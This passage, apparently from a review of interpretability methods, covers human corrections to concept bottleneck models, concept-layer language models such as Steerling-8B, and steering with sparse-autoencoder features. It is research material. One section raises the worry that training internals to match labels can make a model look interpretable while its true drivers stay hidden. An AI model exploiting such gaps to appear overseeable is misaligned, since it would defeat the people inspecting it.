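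They attribute this to unfamiliar combinations of concept values. If a person marks a bird's crown as yellow while the model's value for its yellow body stays low, f receives a description that matches hardly any bird in the training data. This can happen even when the list of concepts is complete, but the harm was greater when the missing concepts mattered more to the answer.

Their remedy adds another term to the loss. During training, the method picks a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more, and charges the model for any increase in error:

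L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This term adjusts f and the unnamed numbers but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts. It cut the share of harmful orders from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

Those shares sound worse than they are, because an order counts as harmful if there is any increase along it, however slight. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms. But these figures are averages over many birds, so they could hide larger harm to individual answers. The orders were also random, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a person starts with the concepts that look most wrong.

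### Unfamiliar images

Corrections matter most when an image is unlike the model's training data, such as a noisy scan that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models whose predictions can also use information outside the concept list benefit least from corrections on such images. They call this problem leakage poisoning.

The main example is the concept embedding model, a design from 2022. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. Both vectors also carry other information about the image, which makes up for missing concepts. But noise in the image distorts both vectors, and selecting the right one doesn't remove the distortion. Even with every concept corrected, these models were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. An ordinary bottleneck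 model was equally accurate on both, because a fully corrected concept list contains nothing computed from the image.

The paper's own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds an image-specific one only as far as the model is sure of the concept:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-specific part

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. About 92 per cent of the image-specific part remains at p = 0.99, and none remains at p = 0.5. Noise in the images tended to make concept predictions less certain, which reduces the leak. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 per cent better than the concept embedding model's.

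MixCEM doesn't make the model robust in general. On the bird images with the shortened concept list, noise in 5 per cent of the pixels cut its accuracy before any corrections from 74.5 to 29.7 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for the concept embedding model. People also can't correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable. The method only works if the model is unsure when it is wrong, so if g confidently misreads an unfamiliar image, most of the misleading part gets through.

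Test images can also differ from training images in their backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in another during testing. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while a joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2 per cent. Concepts helped because many species share them, so "black wings" appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one background.

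### People who are unsure or mistaken

All the corrections so far came from an oracle, which is always correct and certain. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when the person isn't sure. A birdwatcher who can't see the tail might want to enter 0.7 instead of 1, and a bottleneck model can take any number as input. But models trained only on definite labels performed badly with such values, even when the simulated uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels helped, as long as the labels weren't too vague.

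Turning a person's doubt into a number is also hard. The people who first labelled the bird photographs could mark a judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and accuracy after corrections depended heavily on what probability the researchers assigned to "probably". The options they spread the doubt over also mattered. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or merely pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over all beak shapes made the corrections much less useful.

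Collins and colleagues asked 89 people recruited online to describe two images of birds each. For each of 28 groups of concepts, participants gave a probability for every option they thought possible. About half of the images were ones the models usually got wrong. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100%. When the researchers fed these answers to the models, some corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a right one wrong. The reference labels were averages for each species, so some of the apparent errors may have been accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

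A designer can make a model less sensitive to wrong concept values, but this also makes good corrections less effective. *REC-CBM* (2026) describes a model that grades written answers from judgements on a marking rubric. Before computing the grade, it pulls every judgement towards the average, so that a single mistake affects the grade less. True corrections still raised the model's accuracy and false ones lowered it, but the true ones helped less than they could have. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead trains a model to decide when to leave a concept to an expert, who may be wrong.

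### Results with real people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a skin disease model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images, on which the model alone was 70 per cent accurate. Seven of them changed concept values, making 93 changes in all. The changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 altered the diagnosis. This is probably because f gave little weight to the concepts the doctors cared about.

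That is weak evidence about corrections, because two people made almost 60 of the changes, and nearly half of all the changes looked more like tests of how the model would react than attempts to fix something. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Their changes made an accurate model's advice worse, while a less accurate model's advice stayed the same or improved.

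The largest test so far, with 705 participants, is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026). To find out when such models help most, the researchers chose two contrasting tasks. One was sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent, which is likely to be familiar. The other was telling two species of sparrow apart, which is less familiar but relies on features that are easier to identify. Each participant judged ten items, and the model, which used only six concepts, was right on eight of them. Participants saw either no advice, the model's answer, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could change.

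| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly (%) | Sparrows judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People who could change the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could make changes never did. Those who did were 86 per cent accurate on the sparrows, significantly above the 79 per cent for people who saw only the answer. More careful people may be more likely to make changes, which could partly explain the higher accuracy, although leaving out people who made no changes produced no such difference for the emails.

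An oracle changes every wrong concept and no right ones. In the sparrow task, people changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. In the email task, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong concepts and 9 per cent of the right ones. Because most concept values are already right, changing even a small percentage of them matters. If a model gets 90 of every 100 values right, people who behave like this would fix about three sparrow concepts and spoil four or five. For the emails, they would fix about two and spoil eight. Some of those changes were probably experiments that people didn't rely on, so the real damage may be smaller. But the sparrow task was easier than most, because Bogani and colleagues had picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and had checked the labels by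 hand.

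## Language models built with a concept layer

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 attributes capture much of what distinguishes them. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, in text on any subject, and no list of named concepts covers everything that requires. The text generators below therefore use unnamed numbers alongside the named concepts. A person can correct only the information that passes through the named concepts, so the more passes through the unnamed numbers, the less a person can correct.

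*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), an early example, put a concept layer inside a language model that generates protein sequences, so that setting a concept's value changed the sequence the model produced.

### CB-LLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to ordinary text, starting with classifiers. For Yelp reviews, ChatGPT listed 248 concepts that might mark a review as positive or negative, such as "overpriced". A second model scored how closely each review matched each concept. The researchers set a score to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed the concept for the class opposite the review's label, then used the corrected scores as training targets.

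That step raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average over four datasets, to roughly the level of an ordinary fine-tuned model. It also built leakage into the concept labels, because they now depend on the answer. For example, a favourable review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for "overpriced", so the concept comes to mean something closer to "overpriced, in a bad review".

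Even so, the name "overpriced" was mostly accurate. When the researchers deleted that concept, the model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79 per cent of those reviews complained about the price.

For text generation, Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and far fewer concepts, just the categories of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. The transformer's output goes to a layer of named concepts and a layer of unnamed numbers, and a final layer scores the next token from both. With this design alone, the final layer could ignore the named concepts, so the researchers added a small classifier that predicts the category from the unnamed numbers, and trained the unnamed layer to make those predictions no better than chance. If the unnamed numbers contain no information about the category,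 the model has to get it from the named concepts.

To test whether they could control the model's output, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a classifier to check the category of the text.

| Dataset | Categories | Right category, with the extra training (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82 | 57 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95 | 69 |
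| News | 4 | 85 | 52 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 76 | 21 |

The last column shows that concepts can match their labels yet have little effect on what a model writes, a caution that applies to everything that follows. Without the extra training, the film-review concepts still identified a text's sentiment correctly 97 per cent of the time, but setting them by hand produced the intended sentiment little more often than chance, because the model wrote its text mostly without using them.

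*Concept Layers* (2025) points out that CB-LLMs remain tied to one task each and depend on an outside language model for their concepts.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B is a general-purpose language model that the company Guide Labs trained from scratch with a concept layer and released in February 2026. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from Guide Labs, mainly from the technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Guide Labs also designed the measures used to judge the model's success.

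Guide Labs used a pipeline of other models, named Atlas, to label the training text with concepts. A model from Mistral gave each of 44 million short passages about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques". The pipeline grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled the whole corpus of about 11 billion passages.

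Nearly all the concepts are topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment, so someone who wants to correct how the model behaves, and not just what it writes about, has few concepts to work with.

Atlas's names for concepts seem good. Guide Labs showed people lists of words typical of a concept and asked how well various names fitted. The raters, who did not know where the names came from, gave Atlas's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This part of the study covered only 34 concepts, and in an earlier round people had found 17 per cent of the word lists incoherent.

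The labels on individual passages are weaker. On new text, a judge model gave the assigned concepts an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5 (2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one). So Steerling learned from many labels that name something the passage only touches on. The judge was the same Mistral model that named the concepts, but people gave slightly higher ratings than it did in spot checks of earlier stages.

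### Splitting the activation into three parts

Steerling doesn't write strictly from left to right. It takes a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, a method known as diffusion. At each position, the transformer produces a final activation h, which in an ordinary language model would go straight to the output layer. In Steerling, a concept module first rewrites it as a sum:

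h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- *Known concepts:* k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where each K is a learned direction for one of the 33,732 named concepts, and each k is a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present.
- *Unknown concepts:* û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further directions, which the model finds for itself during training. They have no names.
- *Residual:* ε = h − k̂ − û is whatever remains. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream.)

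In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones count at each position.

The output layer gives each token y a score by multiplying h̄ with a weight vector W_y. Because h̄ is a sum, the score is too:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the concept "risk" has the value 0.9, and multiplying its direction by the weights for "diversify" gives 2. The concept then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the score of "diversify", and setting the concept to zero at this last step removes exactly that amount. In one of Guide Labs' examples, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model gives advice about diversification. The concepts that contributed most include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

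The breakdown is exact because ε is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to h. A list of random directions would give an equally exact breakdown. Only training can make the model rely on the named part, and Guide Labs acknowledges that if the model relies mostly on the residual instead, the breakdown is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

### The four training losses

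Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

*Language modelling loss.* L_LM is the usual error in predicting the hidden tokens, computed from h̄.

*Concept loss.* L_concept compares the model's concept values with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage, but the model has a value for every token, so the method first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

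P(c in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − k_c,t)

Here k_c,t is the value of concept c at token t. For three tokens with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84, so a high value at one token is enough to make the result high.

The reconstruction loss L_rec is the average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖², where k̂_true is the known part computed from the labels. It trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of h that the labelled concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual.

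The independence loss, L_indep, penalises covariance between k̂ and û. If the unknown concepts contained a second copy of "tenancy law", switching off the named concept would leave the copy active.

To support these losses, Guide Labs randomly dropped part of the residual during training so that the model couldn't rely on it. To limit leakage, it also replaced the model's own concept values with the labelled ones, always at first and half the time later on. It phased out this replacement in the last stage of training because no labels are available when people use the model.

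### Turning a concept up

To make the model write about concept c, Guide Labs scales its direction to length one, e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖, and adds it to the activation at every position still blank, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γe_c

The steering strength γ has to differ between concepts, because some directions affect the output more than others. Guide Labs sets it to

γ = τ / max_y(e_c · W_y)

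so that every concept can raise the score of its most favoured token by the same amount τ. If one direction raises its top token by 0.5 per unit and another by 2, then τ = 4 gives them strengths of 8 and 2.

Unlike the radiologist's correction of the knee model, this change goes into the transformer's layers, before the concept module computes any values. It is ordinary steering, except that the direction is one of the model's parameters rather than an estimate made after training.

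### Turning a concept down

Suppression uses a negative γ and also changes the token scores directly. Let a_c[v] = e_c · W_v be the amount by which the concept's direction raises the score of token v. The obvious correction is to subtract it, with a strength s:

score of v → score of v − s · a_c[v]

But a_c[v] is negative for many tokens, so subtracting it raises their scores. Guide Labs shows this for a concept about academic and commercial publishing, whose direction favours "ISBN", "Penguin" and "Press" and points away from "problem" and "breakpoint". With invented numbers, if a_c is 2 for "ISBN" and −1 for "breakpoint", then s = 3 lowers the score of "ISBN" by 6 and raises that of "breakpoint" by 3. Suppressing the publishing concept therefore makes the model start writing about debugging.

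The remedy is a ReLU gate, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

score of v → score of v − s · max(0, a_c[v])

"ISBN" still falls by 6, and "breakpoint" stays where it was. The other words share the probability taken from the publishing words in proportion to what they already had. The formula doesn't account for context, so "press" gets the same penalty in an instruction to press a button as in the name of a publisher.

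Guide Labs gives examples of suppression used alone but no success rate. Besides the publishing example, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) includes one in which a tenant asks how to recover a deposit while the concept for landlord and tenant law is switched off.

### How well steering worked

Guide Labs did measure amplification. It steered a late version of the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, following AXBENCH's evaluation scheme. A judge model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

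| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than a prompt did, but it made the writing much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active in the concept module, however strongly Guide Labs injected them. For these concepts, the model's detector didn't respond to the model's own direction for the same concept.

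Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered an injected direction during training. The company therefore added four short phases of practice on text with concept labels for individual tokens. One new loss trained the module to detect the injected concept, and another trained the model to raise the probability of words typical of it. In a smaller trial that isolated the effect, the practice raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but it raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Most of the gain in concept scores between pretraining and the final model therefore probably came from ordinary further training.

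The final combined score of 1.148 is just below what a simple prompt achieved on the earlier version. When Guide Labs computed the combined score for each text separately and then averaged the results, it was only 0.963, so many texts had the concept or the quality but not both. Because training directly rewarded words typical of the concept, a high concept score may partly reflect vocabulary.

An earlier test by Nguyen used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

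The experiment closest to correcting bad behaviour is in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). On a sample of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 80 per cent of the time, and concept control reduced this to 29 per cent. Guide Labs reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples produced a smaller improvement.

However, the figure combines two methods. One suppresses the concepts behind a harmful answer. The other takes the whole pattern of concept values that goes with the sentence "I cannot help with that" and applies it to the harmful request, which produces a refusal without identifying what was wrong. The combined result doesn't show how much the named concepts contributed. The test also used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how the same controls affect harmless ones. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

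### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs claims more broadly that a concept layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount however large the model gets. To test this, it trained many smaller models with and without the layer, some generating text left to right and others using diffusion. The models with the layer had slightly higher prediction errors, and the gap didn't widen as training compute grew. This makes sense because the concept list stays the same size while the rest of the model grows, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89 per cent in the smallest model to 4 per cent in Steerling.

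The comparison with plain models only covers training runs of up to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while Steerling took 7.6 × 10²², or 760 times as many. The fixed disadvantage of concept models is therefore an extrapolation at Steerling's size. Extrapolating from small concept models predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with compute. In the small models, all four of its measures improved: how well the model detects concepts, how separate the known and unknown parts are, how much of the output comes through the concept module, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name. These trends were noisy, explaining 50 to 73 per cent of the variation. During Steerling's own pretraining, concept detection got slightly worse after an early improvement, and the known and unknown parts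 became much more entangled in the final third, though later training partly reversed this. Using a different measure, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had found in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that concept detection was flat across model sizes. Interpretability measured this way probably doesn't decline with scale, but it is less certain that it keeps improving.

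On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averages 51.6 per cent. Guide Labs describes this as within about 10 per cent of six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models average 57.8, but their scores vary widely. Steerling beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), each trained with about twice its compute. But LLaDA 8B, which also uses diffusion and about twice the compute, scores 61.8, and OLMo 2 7B scores 67.3 with four times the compute. The six models also differ from Steerling in training data and many other ways, so these gaps don't measure the concept layer's effect on performance.

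### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Soon after the release, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model's internals to match labels could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". The post links this to a known worry in AI safety that if developers train a model on the same signal they use to inspect it, the signal may improve while what it was meant to reveal stays hidden.

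Without the extra training, CB-LLM's concepts matched their labels but controlled very little of its output. The objection is wrong about the last step in Steerling, because concept values enter the token scores directly and removing one changes the scores by a known amount. The important measure is the share of the scores that comes from named concepts.

According to Guide Labs, the concept module supplies 87.6 per cent of the output scores on text the model hasn't seen. At the release, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gave a figure of over 84 per cent and reported that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both percentages count known and unknown concepts together, so most of the output could still pass through concepts that nobody has named. The model has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and four times as many unknown concepts can be active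 at once.

The way Guide Labs calculates the share can also make the residual look less important than it is, because it adds the sizes of the three contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +3 to a token's score, the unknown ones −2.5 and the residual +0.3. The concept module's share is then 5.5 / 5.8, or 95 per cent. But the known and unknown contributions mostly cancel, so the residual supplies 0.3 of the final score of 0.8.

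The residual appears to be useful. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual. Guide Labs later compared small models with and without one, and kept the residual in Steerling because the models without it lost too much capability.

Leakage can also make the concept names incomplete. In Guide Labs' example, the value of a "sports" concept carries information about gender too, but the breakdown by concept would still be exact.

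Even a perfect breakdown would cover only the final step. The layers below the module, which compute the concept values, are as opaque as those in any other transformer. The breakdown can show that "Risk and Danger" raised the score of "diversify", but not why the model associated the question with risk or whether earlier layers had already determined the advice. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

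Guide Labs' steering tests measure whether a topic appears in the text and whether the model refuses. Unlike the tests on image classifiers, they don't measure how many wrong answers a correction fixes or how many right answers it makes wrong.

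## Steering named features in an ordinary language model

Guide Labs built Steerling's concept directions into the model. Most language models have no built-in concept directions, so anyone correcting one by steering must first find a direction that represents the concept, then choose how to change the activation along it and by how much. A bad choice at any step can ruin the correction, so you can't tell from a poor result which choice was wrong.

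### Where directions come from

The simplest method takes the difference between two average activations. Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, which average (5, 4) on passages about baseball and (1, 4) on other passages. The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction d = (1, 0).

Someone else has already trained the sparse autoencoder, so the person needs no examples of her own. She looks through its dictionary for a feature with the right label, but she may have to choose among tens of thousands of features or more, and she depends on the label being accurate.

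The model's own neurons also supply directions. A transformer's feed-forward block, F in the formula for one layer, is a sum over thousands of neurons:

F(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each a is a number that one neuron computes from the current activation, and each w is a fixed vector stored in the weights. An active neuron therefore adds a multiple of its w to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" for this reason. To steer with a neuron, a person adds its w to the residual stream by hand, whether or not the neuron would have been active.

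### Adding, clamping and removing

If an activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction is d = (1, 0), the position of h along d is h · d = 3. The table shows three ways to change this position and how each affects a second activation, (0, 4), in which the concept is absent.

| Operation | Formula | From (3, 4) | From (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with strength 2 | h + 2d | (5, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Clamp to 10 | h + (10 − h · d)d | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
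| Remove | h − (h · d)d | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Adding a concept moves every activation by the same amount, so a token that already had much of the concept ends up with more of it than the others. Clamping moves every activation to the same position, regardless of where it started. Removing a concept means clamping it to zero, which does nothing where the concept was absent and so can't repair an omission.

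People often suppress a concept by adding it with a negative strength instead, which is a different operation. Subtracting 5 turns (3, 4) into (−2, 4) and (0, 4) into (−5, 4). The first coordinate is now negative in both cases. Such values may have been rare during training, and a negative amount of a concept has no obvious meaning.

Clamping an SAE feature takes one more step, because the SAE doesn't reconstruct the activation exactly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the usual procedure. They compute the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, set the chosen feature to a new value c, rebuild the activation from the dictionary, and add the missing part back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

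h′ = h + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's own value. The SAE's encoder computes f, and it needn't equal h · d. If f is 2.5 in the example, setting the feature to zero gives (0.5, 4), so a little of the direction remains after the person has "removed" it.

All these operations act at one layer (sometimes several) and usually on every token, including those in the person's question.

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude, which brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. This showed that a single labelled feature could control a production model's output. However, the demonstration covered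 only one feature, chosen for its striking effect, and gave no success rate.

### How far to push

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of an activation at the layer they steered in three small models, and found it was about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A strength of 500 is about a third of a typical activation in Qwen but 14 times a typical activation in Llama. Relative strength can also vary within one model. In Qwen, activations were only about 840 long on the tokens the model wrote itself, so the same strength was relatively much larger there than on the prompt.

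The useful range of steering strengths is narrow. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude in Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature. The best strengths were around half the size of a typical activation at the steered layer. With weaker steering the model seldom mentioned the tower, and with stronger steering its text became incoherent.

Different features also need different steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, and generated 20 answers at each, or 400 answers per feature. That is feasible in research but a lot of work for someone who wants to fix one mistake.

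Choosing a strength also requires some way to tell when the text has broken down. The usual automatic checks miss many breakdowns, so a strength that passes them may still be too high. They flag very short answers and answers that repeat one word or character many times in a row. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with a feature at strength +500, such a check flagged none of the 96 answers. But the answers had less than half their normal variety of words, and only 12 were free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

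### AXBENCH

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published the first comparison of the main steering methods on the same task. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, steering at two layers of each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they used 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a recipe, while working the concept into its response.

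A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept was there, whether the answer did what the instruction asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scheme. With a feature for alcohol turned up, their model correctly gave "bonsoir" as the French for "good evening" and then added a warning about drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

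The table gives the averages for the layer of each model at which SAE features did better, and for all four settings together.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit of the activations) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small additions to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
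| Difference between averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Prompting matched the best trained method on the smaller model and did much better on the larger one, presumably because larger models follow instructions better.

ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as SAE features did. A single direction can therefore steer much better than SAE features did here, if it is trained for steering. Linear probes, in the last row, were nearly the best method for detecting whether a concept was present but the worst for steering. A method can therefore be good at detecting a concept and bad at steering with it, as the theoretical work of Garg and colleagues suggests.

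Prompting has an obvious advantage over steering because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow prompts, while nobody trained it to respond sensibly to a vector added to layer 20. That advantage still matters in practice, since a person with a misbehaving model can use whichever method works.

In one test, feature steering changed the targeted behaviour more than prompting did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy and coherence. Sprejer and colleagues compared the two methods on 14 written requests in *Mind the Performance Gap*, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the steering, they used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses the features and their strengths based on a written request.

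### Choosing better features

SAE features may have done badly in AXBENCH because Wu and colleagues used the wrong features, or the right ones with the wrong labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 by matching features to tags that people had already written, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature.

They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with words like "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active. They counted a share above some threshold as a guess that the post had a given tag, then compared the guesses with the actual tags. Their score penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag found on 1 per cent of posts, one false alarm counts about ten times as much as one missed post. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that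 seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well on several of the forums as LoRA had in AXBENCH. LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model and ordinary SAE features less than 0.2, so this is a large improvement. Prompting still worked better than SAE features. It had scored almost 1.1 in AXBENCH, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they are simpler.

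Part of the gain comes from finding good features and not only from labeling them properly, since the features the method picked steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels. AXBENCH had used SAEs with relatively many active features, because those were the ones with published labels, but switching to sparser SAEs made little difference. Removing the filter for effect on the output also changed little.

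The comparison still gives SAEs an advantage, because Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best-matched pairs of feature and tag and then measured those. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested how well each method could produce it. A person correcting a mistake also starts with a concept, because the mistake determines it, and there may be no well-matched feature for that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B, where they couldn't steer well with the available SAEs.

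They also found faults in the grading. When a feature for Spain was turned up, the model wrote a Spanish comment in some code, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Errors like this lower the scores of any method that brings in a concept indirectly. A small trial in which Danish students graded the answers found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

SAEs also tend to split a broad concept into several narrower features, so "baseball" might become separate features for scores, players and stadiums. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that steer with many features at once. These methods rank features by how much they differ between examples with and without the target behaviour, then combine the top k.

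Adding more features soon stopped helping and sometimes did harm. The researchers also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100, so the top 100 left out some useful features. To fix this, the researchers start with the highest-ranked features and add others with similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones.

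This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but the typical gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, was in making Llama 2 7B's output less toxic. Combinations of SAE features also beat a plain difference between averages in most of these tests, whereas the plain difference beat SAE features in AXBENCH. A single feature may be too small a part of most behaviours. But when a person changes a hundred features, a colleague can no longer check the correction by looking at a single name.

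The methods that now do best on AXBENCH don't use named features. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a network, trained once for each model, that adjusts how the attention blocks process text to suit the context. It works on concepts that were not in its training data, and the paper reports higher overall scores than earlier methods on AXBENCH, where prompting had been the best. Steering may therefore catch up with prompting, but without the readable record that named features provide.

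### Why a label may not describe the effect

Labels usually describe what activates a feature. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction, which differs from the encoder direction the SAE uses to detect the feature. It does so on passages where the feature would normally be inactive, and often at strengths the model never reaches by itself. The labelling procedure doesn't test whether the label still fits under those conditions.

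Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at five steering strengths.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
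| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Disclaimers became rarer as the strength fell below zero, as expected if the label described the feature's effect. Above zero they should have stayed or increased, but they disappeared there too. At +500 the model wrote like a philosopher and declared itself "deep in contemplation and introspection", so someone who turned this feature up to make the model more modest about its own mind would have got the opposite.

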